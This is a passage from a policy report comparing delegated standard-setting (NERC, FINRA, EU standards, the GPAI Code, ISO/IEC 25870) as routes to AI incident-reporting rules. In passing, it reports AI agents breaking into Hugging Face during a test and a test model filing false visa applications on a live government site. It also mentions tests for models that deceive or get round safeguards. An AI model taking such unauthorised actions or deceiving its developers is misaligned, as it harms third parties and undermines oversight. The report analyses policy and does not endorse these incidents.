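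Companies whose equipment cannot meet a requirement have had to apply for an exception. In the new standards, NERC proposed to let them excuse themselves "per system capability", without applying or telling anyone. FERC objected that neither it nor NERC would know how many exceptions companies were using, apart from those that auditors happened to find. FERC could not strike out the phrase. It approved the standards but ordered NERC to produce clear criteria for using an exception, make companies report each one, and send FERC an anonymised summary every year. NERC could put the criteria in the standards, its procedural rules or guidance.

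This text had nearly the same weakness as CIP-008-6, because it let a company judge for itself whether a duty applied. This time FERC noticed the problem before companies began to rely on the wording. Industry still got most of what it wanted, because companies will no longer need permission for each exception.

NERC opened the drafting project for these standards in 2016 and first filed them in July 2024. FERC took 20 months to approve them, although NERC supplemented its filing during that time. They become compulsory on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), though companies may adopt them sooner. An industry whose technology changes every few months could not wait that long for a revised definition.

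A change to NERC's other reporting standard, EOP-004, moved faster in its final stage. That standard covers events such as a sudden loss of generation. Its size thresholds suited large conventional power stations, so companies did not have to report several episodes in which many solar plants across a wide area cut their output together. NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) describes these episodes as evidence of systemic risk that companies should report. The industry voted on a second draft of the revision in January 2026, and NERC's *Board of Trustees Annual Meeting* (2026) lists the standard on the trustees' agenda for 17 June. FERC approved it on 26 June, according to Texas RE (2026). The project began in 2023, so the correction took about three years despite the quick approval.

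### How the SEC's power over FINRA differs

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-profit that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It drafts rules for its member firms and files them with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC then has 45 days to approve a rule, reject it or open a longer review, and can extend that period to 90 days. The whole process can take up to 240 days. If the SEC misses its final deadline, the rule counts as approved. Section 215 sets no comparable deadline for FERC. Some rule changes, mostly administrative, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

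Section 19(c) of the Securities Exchange Act also lets the SEC add to, delete from or cancel FINRA's rules through its own rulemaking, a power that FERC lacks. The SEC seldom uses this power, and courts limit it. In 1988 the SEC amended the rules of stock exchanges and FINRA's predecessor to bar them from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck down the change in 1990 because it went beyond the purposes of the Act.

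FINRA's Rule 4530 requires firms to report certain events, including some violations of securities law and customer complaints that allege theft or forgery, within 30 days. The 30 days generally start when the firm knows or should have known of the event. A firm therefore cannot delay the deadline by failing to reach a conclusion, whereas a grid company can under CIP-008-6. NERC could adopt the same wording without a change to section 215.

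Member firms do not normally vote on FINRA's rules, which removes one obstacle that NERC's drafters face. Like NERC, FINRA must deal with constitutional objections to private regulators, which a later section considers.

### Which features did the work

FERC's power to order a standard by a fixed date seems to have mattered most. NERC recommended a wider definition of reportable incidents in 2017, but it produced the new text only after FERC demanded it, and then did so within months. Work to fix the threshold began with a recommendation from NERC's own staff and was unfinished three years later. That task is harder, since it requires defining an attempt, which the first drafters avoided. But a volunteer drafting team that sometimes lacks a quorum probably needs an outside deadline. NERC's slow progress on cold-weather standards, discussed in a later section, raises the same concern.

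Approval and enforcement also mattered, and FERC had to defend both against a proposal from NERC. NERC agreed that companies should report more, but wanted to collect the information through a standing data request under its own procedural rules, which it argued it could write faster and revise more easily. FERC conceded that a data request would be faster, but refused because its staff would get only an informal look at the request, NERC could not penalise a company that ignored it, and nobody would routinely audit the answers. A government that certifies a drafter but lets it collect reports outside the approved standards could lose control of the reporting it most wanted to supervise.

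Requiring an annual public summary added little work and proved valuable. Without it, people outside NERC and the companies might have assumed that the wider definition had worked.

The drafters' expertise helped less than the case for delegation would suggest. They turned a general order into workable deadlines and lists of systems within months, but they left companies to write the definition that most needed technical judgement. They may have done so because the definition was hard to write, as EnergySec had warned, but leaving it to companies also suited those that voted on the standard.

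Giving FERC the SEC's power to amend rules would not necessarily have helped. FERC could have remanded CIP-008-6 in 2019 and demanded a minimum threshold, but it approved the standard. It had no published test showing which attempts companies would report under their own criteria. If NERC had tested the draft on a few months of real logs, much as the second section suggested for AI standards, FERC's staff could have seen the gap before the standard was approved.

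## Proposals for a delegated body for frontier AI

AI executives, officials and researchers have all proposed bodies for frontier AI that resemble FINRA or NERC. Most proposals are about testing models before release and do not mention incident reports. The main exception is a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to run themselves. Its rules would not need government approval, so it would not be a delegated body.

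### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA and overseen by the federal government.

The body would define a frontier model as any model that scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks the body chose. Developers would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards. It would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

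Sharing models would be voluntary to begin with. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for this change and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

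Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and world-class technical staff. The board in the essay's proposal would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority, alongside members from industry and government. He hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

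Hassabis's essay does not mention incident reporting. The closest it comes is saying that developers would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. That would miss much of what companies disclosed later in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a model that Anthropic was testing filed visa applications on a live government site. A body that first sees a model 30 days before release might never hear about such events. FINRA has a rule on reporting events, so a body modelled on it could have one too, but Hassabis did not propose that.

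### From federal oversight to none

The Trump administration was considering a similar body. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, a larger role in jointly setting safety standards.

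Congress could choose an agency other than the SEC to supervise a delegated body for AI, preferably one with more AI expertise. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it, but Congress gave FERC a comparable role over NERC in section 215.

The plan for a supervised body then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). By the end of the month, the three companies reportedly planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively named the body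 the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The Authority's standards would reportedly cover how companies report safety incidents, how they test models before release and how outside auditors become certified. It is the only one of these new bodies whose reported job clearly includes writing an incident-reporting standard. The details are uncertain because they come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information and from follow-up reports, and Stan notes that her publication had not verified the original story. Nobody has said what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Without a law behind the rules, a company that disliked a reporting trigger could presumably leave.

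### A version of NERC for AI

Christopher Covino, a policy researcher, had already suggested NERC as the model in an article for the think tank CEPA, apparently published in the second half of 2024. Under his proposal, Congress would authorise a private body to write and enforce standards for AI developers, and a government agency would approve the standards and could ask for new ones. He thought this could start from the Frontier Model Forum and developers' existing safety commitments.

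His argument is mostly political. He expected Republicans and industry lobbyists in Washington to block a conventional regulator, but noted that Republicans had sponsored a bill to create a non-government body to write cybersecurity standards for water utilities. The utilities supported the bill. AI developers would prefer no regulation, but he thought they might eventually accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. He conceded that AI developers have far more influence over legislators than small water utilities do, and that the electricity industry's system took decades to develop.

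Covino does not mention incident reporting either, although a body with NERC's powers could write a standard on it. The harder problem is that he starts with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies the body would regulate. Section 215 requires the certified body to be independent of those it regulates, so the Forum would have to change its governance before a government could certify it under similar conditions. The Forum has also argued that companies should share most near misses voluntarily, so an approving agency might have to order it to write a broader standard than its members want.

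### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in a June 2026 essay for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The agency would have this power from its first day, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares both plans with a proposal from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards.

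These accounts of Amodei's plan concern testing and blocking models, not reporting incidents. Copying the FAA would not settle who drafts a reporting standard, because the FAA does not write the reporting standard for aviation accidents. Anthropic's draft bill, which became public four months after the essay, does cover incidents, but it would require the government to get a court order before blocking a model.

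Stavros Gadinis objects to an AI agency because the White House would control it, and argues instead for independent standard-setting and auditing (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). His worry has some support, since the agency that issued the federal crash-reporting order relaxed it after a change of president. But a delegated body would not entirely avoid this problem, because government officials would still have to approve its rules.

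Anthropic is involved in both approaches, and they are compatible. A private body could draft the reporting standard, and a federal agency could approve it, receive the reports and keep the power to stop a model.

### What happened to California's SB 813

California considered having private bodies receive AI incident reports, then dropped the idea. The 2025 version of SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have sent developers' reports to state-approved private bodies. That September, a separate law, SB 53, directed such reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

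One earlier version of the bill would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission with power to adopt regulations and charge fees. The commission would have designated independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess companies' plans for reducing risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more modest law on 9 September 2026, which provides for neither a commission nor incident reports.

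The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, to write the criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider existing standards and convene advisory working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it makes the decisions itself.

To become an IVO, an auditor must show that it has qualified staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. It may charge them market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It also proposes its own benchmarks and methods for assessing models, but none of this lets it set rules for developers.

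Developers do not have to use an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. A company might still want an assessment because it could help in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. In such a case, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

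The law could still improve incident reporting indirectly. It defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which includes SB 53's reporting duty. A developer could therefore hire an IVO to check whether its monitoring catches critical safety incidents and whether its staff classify them correctly. The IVO would have to apply the Legislature's definition, which covers stolen weights only when the theft results in death or injury, and could not replace it with a better one.

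### Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, meaning those that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for their assessments.

As in California, each IVO would propose its own methods. The Under Secretary could license an IVO only after finding that every part of its plan was adequate and that it was independent of the AI industry. Once licensed, the IVO would see the company's unredacted records and, at least every six months, send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a fix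 that the company failed to make.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this flexibility the bill's greatest strength. Congress would set the goal, and private specialists would compete to find the best way of checking whether it is met. The idea comes from a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, likewise argues that competing verifiers' methods can keep improving, unlike detailed rules in a statute.

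King also expects competition to reward good work, because developers will avoid a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. But they might also avoid one known to be strict. Since each company chooses its own verifier, much depends on whether the Under Secretary is willing to revoke licences. The Under Secretary may have little help. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes its implementing office in a single line of the definitions, then assigns it a long list of rules to write.

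Developers would send incident reports directly to the Under Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, an IVO would separately have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An incident could prompt this alert, but the alert would not replace the developer's report.

IVOs could still influence which events companies report. A developer's safety framework must cover how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the IVO judges whether the framework is adequate. One IVO might therefore tell a company that its test for "loss of control", which the bill does not define, is too narrow, while another accepts the same test at a competitor. The Under Secretary could reduce such differences through the bill's minimum requirements for frameworks, which have to address how developers identify incidents. But the Under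 Secretary still could not define an incident, and the requirements would not cover smaller frontier developers, which must report incidents but need no framework.

The bill also has IVOs make a judgement that seems to belong to officials. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Engineers can estimate parts of that risk, but deciding how much risk of mass death the public should accept in return for a useful product means weighing competing interests. A private company hired by the developer would be the first to make that judgement.

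### Assessing companies and writing their rules

FERC's certification lets NERC draft binding standards only because Congress provided for that in section 215. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act contain no such provisions for IVOs, so certification allows an IVO to assess companies but not to write the rules they must follow. An IVO's findings apply only to the company it examined, and no one else has to follow its methods.

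The table shows how little of this activity concerns the drafting of incident-reporting rules:

| Proposal | What the outside body would write | Government's role | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Tests and thresholds for frontier models | Oversees the body | Not mentioned |
| Bessent's plan | Safety standards, with industry | SEC oversees the body | Not mentioned in press accounts |
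| Covino's version of NERC | Binding standards for developers | Approves standards and requests new ones | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's agency | Nothing; the agency would regulate | Tests and blocks models | Not mentioned in press accounts |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | None | Yes, reportedly |
| SB 813, 2025 version | Methods for assessing developers | Approves the private bodies | Private bodies would receive the reports |
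| SB 813 as signed | Each IVO's own methods | Writes the criteria for IVOs | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Each IVO's own methods | Licenses IVOs and sets minimum requirements | Reports go to the Under Secretary |

A government that wanted one of these organisations to draft the reporting standard would need a statute that assigns it the task, requires companies to comply, and gives an agency the power to approve or remand the text. Adding "incident reporting" to what an IVO assesses would produce only opinions about reporting, which would probably differ from one IVO to another.

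### Whether the largest companies would control the body

The main objection to an industry-funded body is that the companies paying for it would control it. Critics say it might go easy on those companies or write rules that only they can afford to follow. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

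The first group of critics points to FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them occasionally than spend what compliance requires. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, according to Kahn.

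This evidence is mostly about enforcement. It gives a government good reason to keep control of penalties, but is less useful for judging whether an industry-funded body can draft a good rule. On drafting, FINRA's reporting deadline is stricter than NERC's, while the gap in NERC's cyber-incident standard is better evidence against letting industry draft the rules.

Supporters of delegation have offered several answers. Hassabis would give independent members a majority on the board and exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier. Covino would let civil society take part and would have Congress choose a technically competent agency to supervise the body. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry.

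An independent board helps only if it controls what the drafters write, and industry staff still fill most of NERC's drafting teams. Hassabis's essay doesn't say who would do the drafting, only that developers would be consulted on the first tests. Board members can also change their outlook. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) points out that FINRA already gives public members a majority, but that concerns remain about conflicts of interest among them.

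One proposal is to pay for different parts of the body's work from different sources. It compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Under this proposal, companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry should pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The definition of a reportable incident would fit with those specifications, and writing it would cost far less than testing frontier models. A government could therefore pay for the reporting standard even if it could not afford to run the whole body.

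Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also warn that an evaluator can examine only what a company lets it see. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. A drafter with no financial ties to the industry could still write a poor reporting trigger if it had never seen records of past incidents.

### What exists in December 2026

No certified body with power to draft incident-reporting rules for frontier AI seems to exist yet. California's law takes effect in January 2027, and its agency has another year to write the criteria for IVOs. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and had gone no further by 9 September. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

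The companies' Standards Authority may arrive sooner, and may have launched since this was written. Hassabis has also backed AI principles that King Charles III presented in London on 4 December, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that they are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. In Washington, the White House and leading companies have released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation.

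If the Authority publishes an incident-reporting standard before Congress acts, a later law could certify the Authority and make its rules binding. NERC's early voluntary standards became binding in roughly this way. The government could order changes, but it would be editing definitions the companies had written for themselves. Congress could avoid this by setting the minimum list of reportable incidents before it certifies any organization.

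## Technical standards and codes that a law gives legal effect

A government can also give legal effect to a text without certifying the organisation that wrote it or giving that organisation new powers. In the European Union, when a company follows a standard on the EU's official list, authorities must presume that the company meets the matching legal requirement. In the United States, an agency can make a private standard part of a binding rule by naming it in the rule. Both methods long predate AI and cover products from toys to gas pipelines. For incidents involving the most advanced AI models, however, the EU has relied on a newer kind of text, a code of practice.

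### How the EU produces a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission requests in support of a particular law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes most of the procedure for the AI Act:

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, pass the work to their joint AI committee, JTC 21. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join it through their national bodies.
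3. The committee writes a draft. Commission officials attend its meetings to spot problems early, but do not draft.
4. National bodies and the public comment on the draft in a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.
5. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins.

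The presumption shifts the burden of proof to an authority that thinks a company has broken the law. A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

The Commission, like FERC with a NERC standard, can refuse to put a text into effect but does not edit it. Unlike FERC, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under the AI Act if the standards organisations reject a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. These specifications create the same presumption.

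The Commission asked for AI standards in ten areas, none of which is incident reporting. The committee's work affects reporting only indirectly, through standards on logging and quality management.

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was the first to complete the procedure. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard creates a presumption of compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which requires companies, among other things, to have procedures for reporting serious incidents. A company that follows EN 18286 can therefore presume that its reporting procedures comply, but not that it was right to leave a particular event unreported.

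### Why the AI standards are late

The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and expected them by August 2025. In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC said the work would run into 2026, according to Euronews (2025). A presentation filed with the Council of the EU attributed the delay to the technical difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, described heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance.

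CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the emergency measures that the two organisations took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard that did well in the enquiry would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. A valid objection made in time could therefore have no effect on the first version that companies had to work with.

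CMS (2025) reports that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC replied that the full working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders.

The measures seem to have worked only in part. The target was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. EN 18286 met it, but CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several others were expected only by April 2027. A standard on AI logging, which would help companies investigate incidents, is planned for publication in June 2027, according to iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). The Commission has been drafting guidelines for companies to use if the standards aren't ready.

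The EU also postponed the high-risk requirements, and the Omnibus cites the late standards as one reason. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so another delay in the committee will not give companies more time.

The postponement also delayed Article 73, which sets the reporting duty for high-risk systems, even though that duty needs no technical standard to work. A legislature could avoid such a delay by giving the reporting duty its own start date.

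### A code of practice written by independent experts

Article 55 separately requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the EU used a different procedure to fill in the details. The Commission appointed independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting. Thirteen of them wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They finished in July 2025, after about nine months. The Commission then found the Code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert, and a board of member-state representatives assessed it separately.

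Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must still report serious incidents and show in some other way that it does so properly. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but they do not get the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard creates. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

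### What the Code requires after a serious incident

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, call the Code's Commitment 9 the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. Its deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, depend on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Deadline for the first report |
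|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after it hears of the incident. A developer that reads about a power cut, for example, has no deadline until it connects the power cut with its model. The Code limits the advantage of not looking for such connections by requiring developers to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Developers must also tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them or to the authorities. A reasonable suspicion that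 the model caused the harm is enough to create the duty to report. The deadlines have an exception for "exceptional circumstances", but Commitment 9 does not say what those are.

The first report must cover:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do
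- anything the developer recommends that the authorities do.

The developer can leave its root-cause analysis for later, and can state that it does not yet have some other information. This addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about deadlines that a company can meet only if it already knows the cause. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so the developer has considerable control over when the 60 days begin. It must keep its records for at least five years.

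A near miss does not require a separate report. It appears only as supporting data when a developer reports a serious incident and has noticed a pattern of near misses that may be connected.

The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure companies dealing with the Commission's AI Office, which receives the reports. But the statement does not prevent a plaintiff in California from using a report as evidence, because a voluntary European code does not bind an American court.

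### A policy decision made by the Code's drafters

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The experts who wrote the Code went beyond technical details by adding these breaches as a reporting trigger. They explicitly included the theft of model weights, with no requirement that anyone be hurt.

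The result is better than California's. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems to qualify as a cyberattack, even though it happened during a test, because the commitment covers a model's whole lifecycle. But the addition has a weak legal basis. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own wording, so a developer could argue that a theft of weights that harmed nobody is not legally a serious incident. An authority might reply that the theft is itself serious harm to property. The EU legislature could settle the matter by adding a few words to the Act, which the Code's drafters had no power to do.

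Their additions also did not cover control incidents, since none of the four triggers mentions loss of control or a model that deceives its developer. Anthropic's false visa applications probably would not qualify, because they caused no serious harm and were not clearly a cybersecurity breach.

The Commission quickly adopted the experts' list of contents. On 4 November 2025, it published a reporting template based on Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so it may soon become clearer how the triggers work in practice.

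The chairs who led the drafting of this part of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, but they did not control who was covered and worried that the number would grow. The Act presumes that a model is in the riskiest class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. A reporting procedure designed for a few very large companies might then apply to many smaller ones. The chairs urged the Commission to adjust the threshold and asked for regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

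### ISO/IEC 25870, an international reporting format

Reports from different countries are hard to combine if each country asks for different data. Public AI incident databases already have this problem. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared two databases, which held 657 and 905 incidents in May 2024, and found only six fields in common: the incident's identification number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Neither database had enough detail to judge how severe an incident was.

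The International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are writing a common incident-reporting format called ISO/IEC 25870. They began in July 2025 at the request of the OECD and are starting from its reporting framework. The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870*, argued that countries were starting to make incident reporting mandatory and would find it much harder to align their formats afterwards.

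Michael Garris, the editor of ISO/IEC 25870, described its working draft in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* at a NIST workshop in May 2026. He said the draft had 36 data elements, up from 29 in the OECD's framework. They fall into five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, the analysis and other matters. The incident category is the largest and describes the harm. To make the format compatible with existing schemes, the drafters examined reporting systems for medical devices, consumer products and software flaws, as well as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

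The draft leaves out when an event becomes reportable, who must report it, who receives the report and who runs the system. It therefore covers almost exactly the work assigned to outside drafters in the second section of this report. The proposal was limited to incidents that "have occurred", but the working draft's definition also covers events that "can result in harm", including near misses. A committee can make that change without burdening anyone, because each government still decides whether companies must report near misses.

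The target publication date is 19 October 2027. The text still has to go through three more drafts, and ISO listed the project at the same early stage in June 2026, so publication could well be late.

Other formats are appearing in the meantime, including one that ETSI, another European standards organisation, published in March 2026 as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting*. If some governments adopt ETSI's format and others wait for ISO/IEC 25870, the standards bodies will have caused the same fragmentation they set out to prevent.

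A reporting format could also become incomplete soon after publication because of AI agents. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts to identify what a report should contain when an attacker compromises an agent. Their list includes what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used and how much autonomy it had. They found no existing standard for reporting such incidents.

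### How American agencies adopt private standards

An American agency can make a private standard binding through incorporation by reference. Its rule names the standard, which then has the same legal force as if the agency had printed it in full. The agency must still follow its usual rulemaking procedure, and the Director of the Federal Register must approve the reference.

When an agency's rule refers to a private standard, the reference covers only the edition the agency names. This prevents a private committee from changing the law by revising its own document, but it means rules go out of date. Federal pipeline-safety rules, for example, named the 2003 edition of an American Petroleum Institute (API) standard on informing the public about pipelines. API published a new edition in 2010, and more than a decade later the rules still named the old one.

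The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards from private bodies instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. The White House budget office explains the policy in Circular A-119, last revised in 2016. Under the circular, a body that writes such standards should be open, balance different interests, follow due process, hear appeals and work by consensus.

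The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan might not meet those conditions if the three companies wrote its standards alone. The circular does not forbid agencies from using private standards that fail the conditions, but the companies' standards would lose the federal preference. Meeting the conditions would not guarantee a balanced result, as the oil industry's reporting standard showed.

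Incorporation by reference would suit the FRONTIER Act fairly well. The Under Secretary of Commerce could adopt ISO/IEC 25870 as the format for reports, while Congress would still decide which incidents must be reported and how soon. Until Congress passes such a law, there is no general federal rule on AI incidents that could incorporate a standard.

### What a common format can and cannot fix

A common format would help most when one incident falls under several laws. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights and someone dies as a result. The developer might have to report within 72 hours in New York, 5 days under the European Code and 15 days in California. With shared data fields, it could prepare most of the report once, and the authorities could compare what they received. The developer would still have to meet three deadlines and apply three legal tests.

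Writing standards by consensus is slow. The first harmonised standard reached the Official Journal more than three years after the Commission's request, while the Code's experts needed nine months. The tasks differed, since the standards cover many kinds of product and the Code's safety chapter covers a handful of companies. But the Code's chairs could also decide after hearing everyone, without having to bring them to agreement as a standards committee must do with its members.

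Defenders of the committees say that the time spent reaching agreement improves the text and makes more people willing to use it. This is a good argument for a data format, which is useful only if many countries adopt it and which can gain fields later. It is much weaker for a description of how to recognise loss of control, which might be out of date before the committee votes on it.

Participation is uneven because taking part takes time and money. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed questions to the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). CEN and CENELEC reply that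 the committee has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standards and has a group devoted to inclusiveness.

The Commission also helps to pay for experts' work on international standards. One programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts across information technology, or roughly €8,000 each. That is useful, but much less than an employer spends when it pays someone to attend meetings for years. Grants for a reporting standard could go mainly to the people whom company experts are least likely to represent, such as incident investigators and groups that work with victims.

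Limited access to the text is easier to fix. CEN, CENELEC and ISO standards are usually sold, and drafts are often confidential. Even the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which trade unions publish to widen participation, says it cannot share details of ongoing projects. Frontier developers can easily afford a standard, but an employee, journalist or injured person checking whether a company should have reported an event may not be able to, or may not know which document to buy.

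Courts in the United States and Europe have dealt with this problem, and a later section considers the European rulings. In the United States, standards incorporated into law must be "reasonably available" to the people they affect, which need not mean free. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that a non-profit could post such standards online because doing so was fair use and did not infringe copyright. The European Code and ETSI's format are both free to download. A government could require the same of any reporting standard before giving it legal effect, rather than rely on non-profits to post it, and could pay the standards body for lost sales if necessary.

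## Failure categories that stay stable

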